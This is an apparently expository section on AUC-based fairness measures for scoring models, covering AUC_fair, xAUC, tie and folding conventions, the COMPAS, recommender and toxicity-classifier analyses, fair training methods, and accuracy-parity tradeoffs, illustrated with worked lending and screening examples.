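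The city first proposed that auditors compare the groups' mean scores, and later that they compare the share of each group above the overall median. By either test, the groups in this example have perfect parity. AUC_fair would do no better, because both distributions are symmetric around 50, which makes it 0.5, the value for parity. Filippi and colleagues propose a different measure with a similar name, AucDI. It is the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate, averaged over every possible overall selection rate. The ratio can't exceed 1, so an advantage at one cutoff can't cancel a disadvantage at another.

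The disagreement can also occur without two clusters. For example, the scores in groups A and B might follow normal distributions centred on 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. (These scores aren't probabilities, but a logistic function would convert them to values between 0 and 1 without changing their order.) A random score from A is equally likely to be above or below a random score from B, so AUC_fair is 0.5.

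| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Signed DP gap | DP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69% | 84% | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | +0.15 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | +0.14 | 0.14 |

A strict threshold favours the group with the wider spread, because more of its members have very high scores, while a lenient threshold favours the other group. The curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it at the midpoint and finishes below it, and the areas between the curve and the diagonal cancel exactly. The largest difference in selection rates at any threshold is 0.16, but the DP ratio would be very poor if an employer hired only the top-scoring 5% or 10% of applicants.

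An AUC_fair of 0.5 rules out only an overall tendency for one group to score higher. Predictions that are independent of group always give 0.5, but predictions that depend on group can give it too, so Zhao and Chen are wrong to treat 0.5 as meaning independence. In the example, AUC_fair is 0.5, yet a score of 4 almost certainly belongs to someone in group A.

### When one group is ahead throughout

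This cancellation can happen only if the curve crosses the diagonal. If group A's selection rate is at least as high as group B's at every threshold, AUC_fair is 0.5 only when the two score distributions are identical. An AUC_fair of exactly 0.5 then guarantees demographic parity at every threshold, but a value close to 0.5 still permits a noticeable gap in selection rates.

Suppose the largest gap is d, at a threshold with selection rates a and b. The curve can't fall as it moves to the right, so between b and a on the horizontal axis its height is at least a. It therefore encloses at least a triangle above the diagonal with two sides of length d, whose area is d²/2. Hence

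d ≤ √(2 × (AUC_fair − 0.5))

An AUC_fair of 0.52 permits a gap of 0.20 even when one group is ahead throughout, and 0.58 permits a gap of 0.40.

The gap and the ratio also vary with the threshold when the curve never crosses the diagonal. Suppose the scores in both groups are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and group A's mean is 0.5 higher. AUC_fair is then 0.64, and the table shows the gap and the ratio at three thresholds.

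| Group B selected | Group A selected | DP gap | DP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.33 |

As the threshold rises, the DP gap improves and the DP ratio gets worse, while AUC_fair stays the same. So when a benchmark reports AUC_fair beside a DP ratio, as Zhao and colleagues do, one model can have a better ratio than another just because it gives positive predictions to more people, without any difference in how the groups' scores compare.

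### Hard predictions

AUC_fair and the DP gap coincide if the analyst computes both from yes-or-no decisions. A hard prediction is a score that can only be 0 or 1, so many pairs tie. Group A wins a pair when the model selects its member and rejects the member of group B, which has probability a(1 − b). The pair ties when the model selects both people or rejects both, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties as half,

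AUC_fair = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2

Žliobaitė derived this linear relation in the 2015 survey. For the bank, it gives an AUC_fair of (1 + 0.18)/2 = 0.59. On the graph, the curve is two straight lines that meet at (0.38, 0.56), and the triangle between them and the diagonal has an area of 0.09.

If a paper computes both demographic parity and AUC_fair from hard predictions, the two measures give the same information, so agreement between them is no extra evidence of fairness. AUC_fair adds information only when it is computed from the scores. A reader who has the two groups' selection rates, a and b, can check which was used. If AUC_fair equals (1 + a − b)/2 for every model, it almost certainly came from the hard predictions.

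### Ties counted as zero

The formula that Zhao and colleagues print has a strict inequality. A pair counts as 1 if the first person's score is higher and as 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a loss for the first group. Yao and colleagues' definition is strict too. The strict version is lower than AUC_fair by half the share of tied pairs:

strict version = AUC_fair − ½ P(S_A = S_B)

The unrounded outputs of a neural network rarely tie exactly, so the difference is usually negligible. It can be large for scores rounded to one decimal place, points-based scorecards and small decision trees, all of which give many people the same score. In Hanley and McNeil's example with CT scans rated on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the pairs tied, and the strict version would have lowered the AUC from 0.893 to 0.841.

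The error is worst for hard predictions, where the strict version becomes a(1 − b). The bank's model selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so the strict version is 0.35, and someone who reads 0.5 as parity would wrongly conclude that the model favours group B. If both groups had a selection rate of p, the strict version would be p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so equal selection rates could never give 0.5. A model that gave everyone the same score would get 0, which is also the value for the greatest possible disparity.

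Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as symmetric around 0.5, so swapping the groups turns 0.6 into 0.4. With a strict inequality, this holds only if there are no ties. For the bank's decisions, the strict inequality gives 0.35 in one order and 0.17 in the other, and the share of tied pairs is 0.49 (the three figures add up to 1 before rounding). Zhao and Chen treat ties in two ways. Their evaluation formula uses a strict inequality, which leaves ties out, but their formula for U counts each tie as half because they give tied people average ranks.

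### Values below 0.5

Zhao and colleagues mark AUC_fair in their results tables with a downward arrow, meaning that lower is better. Taken literally, the arrow would make 0.30 a better result than 0.50, although at 0.30 one group wins 70% of the pairs. The arrow makes sense only if every value below 0.5 is first folded above it:

folded AUC_fair = max(AUC_fair, 1 − AUC_fair)

Folding replaces any value below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.30 becomes 0.70 and no result can be lower than 0.5. All the values in the paper's two main results tables are above 0.5, which is consistent with folding, but the printed formula has no folding step. The values could also all be above 0.5 without folding if the first group tended to score higher in every test.

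Zhao and Chen's results show how the convention can change a ranking. They predicted students' final grades and compared men with women. Their rank method had an AUC of 0.507 and a competing method had 0.483, so the competing method ranks first if lower values are taken as better. Folding the values around 0.5 gives 0.507 and 0.517, which puts the rank method slightly closer to parity. The difference means little, however, because the competing method's result varied by 0.036 between runs.

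The average AUC_fair across domains also depends on whether values are folded before or after averaging. Suppose a model has an AUC_fair of 0.40 in one target domain and 0.60 in another. Averaging first gives 0.50, which looks like parity. Folding first changes the 0.40 to 0.60, so the average is 0.60. If the domains are two cities where a bank operates, the second result is more useful, because an advantage for group A in one city doesn't help members of group A in the other.

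Folding makes small samples look unfair, for the same reason that the absolute DP gap does. When two groups have identical continuous score distributions, the standard error of AUC_fair is

√((n_A + n_B + 1) / (12 × n_A × n_B))

With 200 people in each group, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.029 under perfect parity, and the folded value (the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC) averages about 0.52. A reported 0.52 from a test of that size is therefore the expected result under perfect parity. With 10,000 people in each group, chance raises the average only about 0.003 above 0.5.

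The greater loss is that folding hides which group has the higher scores. A model might favour men in the source domains and women in the target, and its folded AUC_fair could be 0.60 throughout. A better summary is the difference between the two winning probabilities:

P(S_A > S_B) − P(S_B > S_A) = 2 × AUC_fair − 1

Statisticians call this Cliff's delta. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning parity, and its sign shows which group scores higher. Tied pairs cancel in the subtraction, so it doesn't matter whether the software counts them as half or as zero. For hard predictions, delta equals the signed DP gap, which is 0.18 for the bank.

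Interpreting the sign of the difference requires knowing what a high score means. In the Chicago data, the AUC of 0.728 corresponds to a difference of 0.456, with the mostly Black tracts tending to have higher scores. The quantity compared is the crime rate, so if a police department used such predictions to decide where to send patrols, the group with the higher scores would be under closer surveillance.

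## AUC scores that use the true label

AUC_fair compares members of two groups whether or not they repaid. Other AUC-based fairness measures use the true labels. Like an ordinary AUC, they compare a positive case with a negative one, but they test whether the model ranks such pairs equally well whichever groups the two people belong to. For these measures, an AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and parity means that two AUCs are equal.

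### Four kinds of pair

With two groups, there are four ways to pair a positive case with a negative one.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Chance that the positive case scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Within-group AUC of A |
| B | B | Within-group AUC of B |
| A | B | xAUC(A, B) |
| B | A | xAUC(B, A) |

The within-group AUC gap is |AUC_A − AUC_B|. It shows whether the model separates repayers from defaulters better in one group than in the other. The cross-group quantities come from Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*:

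xAUC(A, B) = P(S_A⁺ > S_B⁻)

xAUC disparity = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)

S_A⁺ is the score of a random positive case from group A, and S_B⁻ is the score of a random negative case from group B. Ties can again count as half.

Eight invented borrowers show how the two measures can differ. In group A, the repayers score 0.9 and 0.7 and the defaulters 0.6 and 0.4. In group B, the repayers score 0.65 and 0.5 and the defaulters 0.3 and 0.2. Every repayer outscores every defaulter in the same group, so both within-group AUCs are 1 and the gap between them is 0. Group A's repayers also outscore group B's defaulters, so xAUC(A, B) is 1. But the group B repayer with 0.5 scores below the group A defaulter with 0.6, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.55, the bank would lend to that defaulter and refuse that repayer.

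The bank's original classifier, with its 200 borrowers, doesn't have this problem. An AUC computed from yes-or-no decisions equals (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2. Both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so all four AUCs are 0.80 and both label-based measures show parity. AUC_fair for the same decisions was 0.59.

### How overall AUC splits

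Every pair of a positive and a negative case belongs to exactly one of the four kinds, so a model's overall AUC is a weighted average of the four AUCs. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all positive cases, and ν_A and ν_B their shares of all negative cases. Then

AUC = π_A ν_A AUC_A + π_B ν_B AUC_B + π_A ν_B xAUC(A, B) + π_B ν_A xAUC(B, A)

The bank has 90 repayers and 110 defaulters, which make 9,900 pairs. Only 30 × 40 = 1,200 of them, or 12%, match a group B repayer with a group A defaulter. If a model had an xAUC of 0.60 on those pairs and an AUC of 0.85 on each of the other three kinds of pair, its overall AUC would still be 0.82. The bank could easily miss how badly the model ranked group B's repayers against group A's defaulters if it looked only at overall AUC.

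### The COMPAS analysis

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States by their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its true and false positive rates differed by race. Its developer, now called Equivant, replied that the scores were fair, partly because the within-group AUCs were about equal. Kallus and Zhou examined whether equal within-group AUCs are enough to show that a score is fair.

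They trained their own logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, instead of using the company's scores. The data covered 6,167 defendants and included age and prior arrests. They trained on 70% of the cases, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. A positive case is a defendant who did not reoffend within two years, and a negative case is one who committed a violent offence, so a high score is good for the defendant. Standard errors are in brackets.

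| Measure | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.701 (0.018) |
| xAUC: this group's positives against the other group's negatives | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.813 (0.018) |
| This group's positives against all negatives | 0.698 (0.012) | 0.781 (0.015) |
| All positives against this group's negatives | 0.766 (0.012) | 0.641 (0.019) |

The model has a slightly higher within-group AUC for Black defendants but puts them at a large disadvantage by xAUC. A Black defendant who did not reoffend outranks a White defendant who did in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races are reversed. The difference in within-group AUC is less than twice its standard error, so it could well be chance, while the xAUC disparity of 0.21 is about seven times its standard error.

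Overall AUC does not reveal how poorly the model ranks pairs with a Black positive and a White negative, the pairs on which it does worst, because they are only about 18% of the total. The figures in the table imply that about 62% of the positives and 71% of the negatives were Black, which makes the overall AUC about 0.73.

Both results can hold at once because within-group AUC doesn't change if everyone in one group gets the same number of extra points. xAUC does. For normally distributed scores, Kallus and Zhou give the formula

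xAUC(A, B) = Φ((μ_A⁺ − μ_B⁻) / √(σ²_A⁺ + σ²_B⁻))

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every standard deviation is 1, positives average 0.82 above negatives in both groups, and White defendants' scores are 0.44 higher throughout. The within-group AUC is then 0.72 for both groups, and the xAUCs are 0.61 and 0.81. These values are very close to the real ones, so a simple shift between the groups' scores can account for nearly all of the disparity.

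The last two rows of the table show which defendants the errors favour. The difference between the groups is 0.125 for negatives and 0.083 for positives. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the errors mainly give undue benefit of the doubt to White defendants who reoffended. Fifteen of these defendants scored above nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

Switching to RankBoost, an algorithm designed to rank positives above negatives, made little difference. Its xAUCs were 0.599 and 0.827. The disparity also appeared in other data.

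| Dataset and positive label | Groups | Within-group AUCs | xAUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Black, White | 0.923, 0.898 | 0.865, 0.944 |
| Framingham: heart disease within ten years | Men, women | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.795, 0.737 |
| German credit: no default | Under 25, 25 and over | 0.726, 0.788 | 0.708, 0.802 |

The COMPAS reversal also appears in the Adult data, and the Framingham data have an xAUC disparity but no within-group gap. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and its disparity could be due to chance.

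### Clicked and unclicked items

Google researchers drew the same distinction for recommender systems, which choose items such as posts or products to show each user. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines pairwise accuracy as the chance that the system ranks an item the user clicked above a relevant item the user did not click. The groups are groups of items, such as posts by people from different demographic groups. Intra-group pairwise fairness requires equal accuracy on pairs from the same group, like a zero gap in within-group AUC, while inter-group pairwise fairness requires equal accuracy on mixed pairs, like a zero xAUC disparity. Both compare items only within one user's list, and only clicks that led to similar engagement afterwards, so that clickbait doesn't count as much as content people value.

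Their example has three items from each of two groups, A and B. The user clicks A1 in a list ordered A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and clicks B1 in a list ordered A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. The clicked item is fourth in both lists and ranks above two of the other five, so pairwise accuracy is 2/5 in each case. Separating same-group pairs from cross-group pairs shows how the lists differ. A1 ranks below both other A items but above two of the three B items. B1 ranks above both other B items but below every A item, which is a much clearer sign that the system is favouring group A.

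Beutel and colleagues applied the measures to a live recommender, looking at a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. They then retrained the model with a penalty on the correlation between an item's group and how well the model ranked it in mixed pairs. The table shows the percentage by which accuracy was higher for clicked items outside the subgroup than for those in it.

| Pairs compared | Original model | Retrained model |
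|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the cross-group difference but did not reduce the within-group difference, which it did not target. Overall user engagement did not change in most live tests.

The within-group figure can mislead because the items in a small subgroup can be very alike, and similar items are hard to rank. When the researchers removed pairs of highly similar items, the within-group difference in the original model disappeared. Likewise, if a bank's applicants from one group all have similar incomes, a low AUC for that group may reflect their similarity rather than a fault in the model.

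### One group against the rest

Jigsaw, a Google unit, works on models that detect abusive comments, where a positive is a toxic comment and the groups are comments that mention different identities. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares each subgroup with the rest of the data, called the background. Subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores above a non-toxic comment from the subgroup. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment from the subgroup scores above a non-toxic background comment. With only two groups, the background is the other group, and BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are the two xAUCs.

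An early version of Jigsaw's model shows why one AUC score isn't enough. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than chance, because harmless sentences with the word scored above toxic sentences without it more often than not. A moderator using a single threshold would have removed many of those harmless sentences.

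Borkan and colleagues also compare cases that have the same label. Their positive average equality gap is

½ − P(S_background⁺ > S_subgroup⁺)

and the negative version uses harmless comments in both places. This amounts to AUC_fair within one label, minus one half, so 0 is parity and the range is −0.5 to 0.5. These gaps can detect a shift too small to put any harmless comment above a toxic one. In a later version of the model, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose to 0.91, but the negative gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word still scored above about 95% of other harmless sentences. Whether that matters depends on the use. It makes no difference to a moderator whose threshold is well above both sets of scores, but it would affect a website that sorted comments by score.

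### A general form

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, show that all these conditions are combinations of five differences:

- C₁ = P(S_B⁻ > S_A⁻) − ½
- C₂ = ½ − P(S_B⁺ > S_A⁺)
- C₃ = AUC_A − xAUC(B, A)
- C₄ = xAUC(B, A) − xAUC(A, B)
- C₅ = xAUC(A, B) − AUC_B

Their general fairness condition is

Γ₁C₁ + Γ₂C₂ + Γ₃C₃ + Γ₄C₄ + Γ₅C₅ = 0

and each choice of the weights Γ gives a different measure.

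| Condition | Combination that must be zero |
|---|---|
| Equal within-group AUCs | C₃ + C₄ + C₅ |
| Equal xAUCs | C₄ |
| Each group's positives rank equally well against all negatives | ν_A C₃ + ν_B C₅ |
| Each group's negatives rank equally well against all positives | π_A C₃ + C₄ + π_B C₅ |
| No average equality gap among positives | C₂ |

The first row holds because the xAUCs cancel in C₃ + C₄ + C₅, leaving AUC_A − AUC_B. Vogel and colleagues credit Borkan and colleagues with the third and fourth conditions but compare each group with the whole population, whereas Borkan and colleagues compare it with everyone outside the group.

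To belong to this family, a condition must hold for every possible score whenever the two groups' positives have the same distribution of features and so do their negatives. AUC_fair fails this test unless base rates are equal. If p_A and p_B are the base rates, and group makes no difference once the label is known,

AUC_fair = ½ + (p_A − p_B)(AUC − ½)

For the bank's classifier this is 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.59, the same value as before. All five differences are zero here, so AUC_fair differs from 0.5 only because group A has more repayers and the model can partly identify them.

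Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal treatment at a given threshold. Vogel and colleagues construct a lending example in which creditworthy people from both groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank would refuse 30% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 60% from the other. At a threshold of 0.72, the refusal rates match, but the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the bad borrowers. They propose requiring the groups' score distributions to match at several chosen points in the range of thresholds the bank might use.

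### Training for equal AUCs

A model can be trained to satisfy these conditions as well as tested against them. An AUC changes only in jumps, as a hard decision does, so training algorithms replace its count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function of the score difference in each pair.

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) sets out two training objectives. Constrained training maximises overall AUC while keeping all cross-group AUCs within a tolerance ε of each other. Minimax training, which the paper calls robust optimisation, maximises the lowest of the overall and cross-group AUCs. Vogel and colleagues use a softer version of constrained training, which maximises overall AUC minus a penalty proportional to the unfairness.

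Constrained and minimax training can select different models. Suppose one model has xAUCs of 0.90 and 0.80, and another has 0.79 for both. With a tolerance of 0.05, constrained training rejects the first and accepts the second, although the second ranks both kinds of pair worse. Minimax training selects the first because its lowest xAUC is higher, but this leaves a disparity of 0.10. A user who cares about the worst-served group has reason to choose minimax training, while one who must show equal performance needs the constraint.

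Both approaches require each person's group label. People may conceal their group in a survey, and faces generated by AI have no true race or sex to record. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a constrained method for data with unreliable group labels. The method requires that no within-group or cross-group AUC exceed the overall AUC. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the others, they must all be equal.

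Wu and colleagues prove that if a model meets the requirement with the recorded groups, no AUC for the true groups can exceed the overall AUC by more than γ, a limit on how far the recorded and true data differ. This limit can be loose. A pair is wrong if either person's group is wrong, so random errors in 10% of records affect 19% of pairs. The method therefore imposes the requirement on the worst possible data within a distance γ of the recorded data.

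One test used the Adult income data, with the recorded sex of half the people changed at random. "Violation" is the largest difference between the overall AUC and any within-group or cross-group AUC.

| Training method | Overall AUC | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.9127 | 0.0766 |
| Vogel and colleagues' method | 0.9012 | 0.0374 |
| Minimax | 0.9012 | 0.0375 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.8984 | 0.0316 |

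The new method has the lowest violation, and its overall AUC is 0.014 lower than that of training without a fairness requirement. But with two groups, reversing the recorded sex in a random half of the records removes all information about sex. All three fairness methods still halved the violation, so the improvement can't have come from the sex recorded in the training data. The minimax method's violation was also almost as low here as the 0.0350 it had with 10% of records changed. The test is therefore weak evidence that the new method succeeds by handling wrong group labels.

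Wu and colleagues also trained detectors of faked videos and tested them on datasets from other sources. With one network design, the violation was 0.009 on test data from the training source and 0.073 on Celeb-DF, one of the other datasets, where the best competing method had 0.141. On DFDC, another of these datasets, the violation was only 0.005, but the overall AUC was 0.609. A detector that guessed at random would have a violation of 0, so a low violation is weak evidence of fairness when the AUC is close to 0.5.

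Developers can also adjust the scores of a finished model. Kallus and Zhou rescaled the disadvantaged group's scores in the COMPAS data with an increasing function, which kept the order within the group. This brought the xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) moves only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's scores, the highest ones, towards the other group's distribution. The highest scorers are the most likely to be true positives, so raising their scores should reduce the xAUC disparity with less damage to the ranking. On COMPAS and two other datasets, this gave a higher AUC than the competing adjustments at every level of disparity. These adjustments require knowing the group of each person scored. Beutel and colleagues could not use them because they knew the group of only a small percentage of items.

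### Wrong labels and unequal base rates

All these measures treat the recorded label as the truth. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable labels and that some applications don't have them. Criminal records are unreliable labels because they show arrests and charges, and many offences lead to neither. If police watch one group more closely, more of its members will count as reoffenders even if the groups behave alike.

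Label errors can create an AUC gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 within each group, but 30% of group B's recorded negatives are really positives, with scores typical of positives. A true positive outscores one of these mislabelled people only half the time, so group B's measured AUC is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71.

AUC scores that use the true label can also hide a serious disparity. Suppose 60 of the bank's 100 borrowers in group B repaid, as in group A, but faulty records list 30 of those 60 as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly has a within-group AUC of 1 in both groups and an xAUC of 1 in both directions, so every label-based measure shows parity, yet the classifier rejects half of group B's real repayers. The label-blind measures do show a disparity,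 with a DP gap of 0.30 and an AUC_fair of 0.65.

Label-blind measures show the same disparity when the bank's records are right as when they are wrong, because even a perfect classifier violates parity when base rates differ. If the records are right, reducing the disparity would generally mean refusing repayers or lending to defaulters. This is the usual reply to the objection, and it is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. The recorded data and the predictions are identical in both cases, so no measure computed from them can show whether the records are right.

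The reply is also weaker than it seems, because real predictors are imperfect. Beutel and colleagues consider a model that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. For the bank, that means 0.60 for everyone in group A and 0.30 for everyone in group B. These scores are calibrated, meaning that the share of people with a given score who repay equals that score. But xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0, the largest disparity possible. The COMPAS model was also well calibrated for both races. Like AUC_fair, xAUC can penalise a calibrated but imperfect score when base rates differ. Kallus and Zhou caution that treating an xAUC disparity as unjust when base rates differ assumes that random members of each group with the same outcome should face similar risks of being misranked.

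Better labels are sometimes available. Beutel and colleagues showed some users two randomly chosen items in random order, so that the old system's ranking could not influence which one they clicked. This removes one source of bias, but the retrieval system that supplied the items might still favour one group. Borkan and colleagues tested their model on artificial sentences written to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless, as well as on real comments rated by people.

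Labels may also be reliable for only some comparisons. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of a video site where sports fans rate sports videos and cooking enthusiasts rate cooking shows. Each set of ratings may be accurate, but comparing a sports rating with a cooking rating may mean little. In such cases, they suggest requiring equal accuracy only within groups or using a label-blind measure across groups.

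A bank should compute both kinds of measure and investigate when they disagree. If the xAUCs and within-group AUCs are all about equal but AUC_fair is far from 0.5, the likely cause is a difference in recorded base rates. The bank then has to check whether its records are right, for instance whether staff recorded late payments as defaults more often for one group.

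## When accuracy conflicts with demographic parity and AUC_fair

If two groups have different base rates, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so any classifier that satisfies parity must make some mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

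### The base-rate bound

Take one group first. Let p be its base rate, r its selection rate and e its error rate, the share of its members who get a wrong prediction. Each false positive adds someone to the selected who isn't a true positive case, and each false negative leaves one out, so

r − p = (false positives − false negatives) / (group size)

The error rate has the same two counts with a plus sign between them. A difference between two counts can't exceed their sum, so

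|r − p| ≤ e

For example, the bank's group A has 8 false positives and 12 false negatives, so its selection rate is 0.04 below its base rate and its error rate is 0.20.

The difference in base rates splits into three steps that pass through the selection rates:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − r_A) + (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − p_B)

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The outer steps are at most e_A and e_B, and the middle one is the DP gap. Hence

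e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − DP gap

With exact parity the last term is zero, which gives Zhao and Gordon's result. At least one group must then have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. A DP gap lowers the bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates by the size of the gap, so the bound reaches zero when the gap equals the difference in base rates. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works, so the bound holds for any algorithm.

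A classifier with a large gap can be accurate, but the gap doesn't guarantee it. The bank's classifier has error rates that add up to 0.40, above the floor of 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

### Base rates of 0.5 and 0.2

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. A perfect classifier has a DP gap of 0.3 and a DP ratio of 0.4. Its yes-or-no decisions give an AUC_fair of 0.65, with ties counted as half. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.3. A model that ranks every repayer above every defaulter can achieve this minimum by selecting the same share of each group, anywhere from 20% to 50%.

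| Classifier | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Accuracy | DP gap | AUC_fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None | 100% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Selects 50% of each group | None | Accepts 30 defaulters | 85% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Selects 35% of each group | Refuses 15 repayers | Accepts 15 defaulters | 85% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Selects 20% of each group | Refuses 30 repayers | None | 85% | 0 | 0.50 |

The three classifiers with parity score the same on every measure, but they treat people differently. Compared with the perfect classifier, selecting 50% of each group gives group B 30 more loans without reducing the number for group A. Selecting 20% of each group denies loans to 30 people in group A who would repay, and gives group B no additional loans.

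Selecting 50% and selecting 20% tie on accuracy only when the groups are the same size. The bound adds the two error rates without weighting them, whereas overall accuracy weights each group by its size. If group B made up a tenth of applicants, selecting 50% would be 97% accurate and selecting 20% would be 73% accurate. Choosing the more accurate option would then put all the mistakes on the smaller group.

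AUC_fair conflicts with accuracy less strictly than the DP gap does. The value of 0.65 assumes yes-or-no predictions. If a perfectly accurate model gives graded scores, the member of group A must still score higher in the 40% of pairs that match a repayer from A with a defaulter from B, and lower in the 10% that match a defaulter from A with a repayer from B. In the other half of the pairs, both people repaid or both defaulted, and their order doesn't affect accuracy. AUC_fair can therefore be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. It is 0.50 if the member of group B scores higher in four fifths of those same-label pairs.

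Such a model would be 100% accurate with an AUC_fair of 0.50, but its DP gap would still be 0.3. Accuracy and AUC_fair necessarily conflict only when the base rates are further apart. With base rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a perfect classifier's AUC_fair is at least 0.72.

### How close real models come to the floor

Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained several versions of a neural network against an adversary, a model trained to predict sex from the network's internal features, and gave the adversary more weight in each version. The minimum in the last column follows from their bound.

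| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | DP gap | Floor for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the lower bound on the sum of the error rates by 0.157, but the sum itself rose by only 0.020. The network without an adversary was already making many more errors than the bound required, so it could change which errors it made without adding many. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 cut the gap by only 0.004 and added 0.065 to the sum, and the bound accounts for very little of that increase. A loss of accuracy after a fairness correction may therefore come from the training method rather than from a conflict between the goals.

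### Rare positives

Suppose a hospital screens two groups of equal size for a disease. In group A, 5% of people have the disease, and in group B, 2% do. The table compares a perfect classifier, a useful one that in each group finds 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, and a rule that labels everyone healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy among sick people and accuracy among healthy people.

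| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | DP gap | DP ratio | AUC_fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.515 |
| Useful | 94.5% | 87.5% | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Everyone healthy | 96.5% | 50% | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |

The rule that finds no sick people scores better than the useful classifier on accuracy, DP gap and AUC_fair. Accuracy and the DP gap provide little information when positives are this rare, and only balanced accuracy shows the rule's failure.

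In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) say that either the true positive rate or the share of positive predictions that are correct is often more useful than accuracy for such data.

The perfect classifier's DP ratio is 0.40, as it was with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, because group A's base rate is again two and a half times group B's. But its DP gap is a tenth as large, and the bound shrinks with the gap, so parity need lower accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Even a drop this small can be serious. One way to reach parity with this drop is to flag 2% of each group, which misses three of every five sick people in group A.

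### When the conflict disappears

If base rates are equal, the floor is zero and a perfect classifier satisfies parity. An imperfect classifier may still violate it, for example by making more false positives in one group.

Equalized odds, meaning equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, doesn't rule out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. For a classifier that satisfies it and does at least as well as chance,

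DP gap = |p_A − p_B| × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the bank, this is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The second factor is at most 1, which agrees with a theorem in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) that such a classifier's gap never exceeds the perfect classifier's.

The product is zero only if base rates are equal or the classifier selects repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the two groups have base rates of 0.33 and 0.10. A classifier that selects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies both conditions but is useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates are unequal, a score that satisfies both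 conditions at every threshold carries no information about the label.

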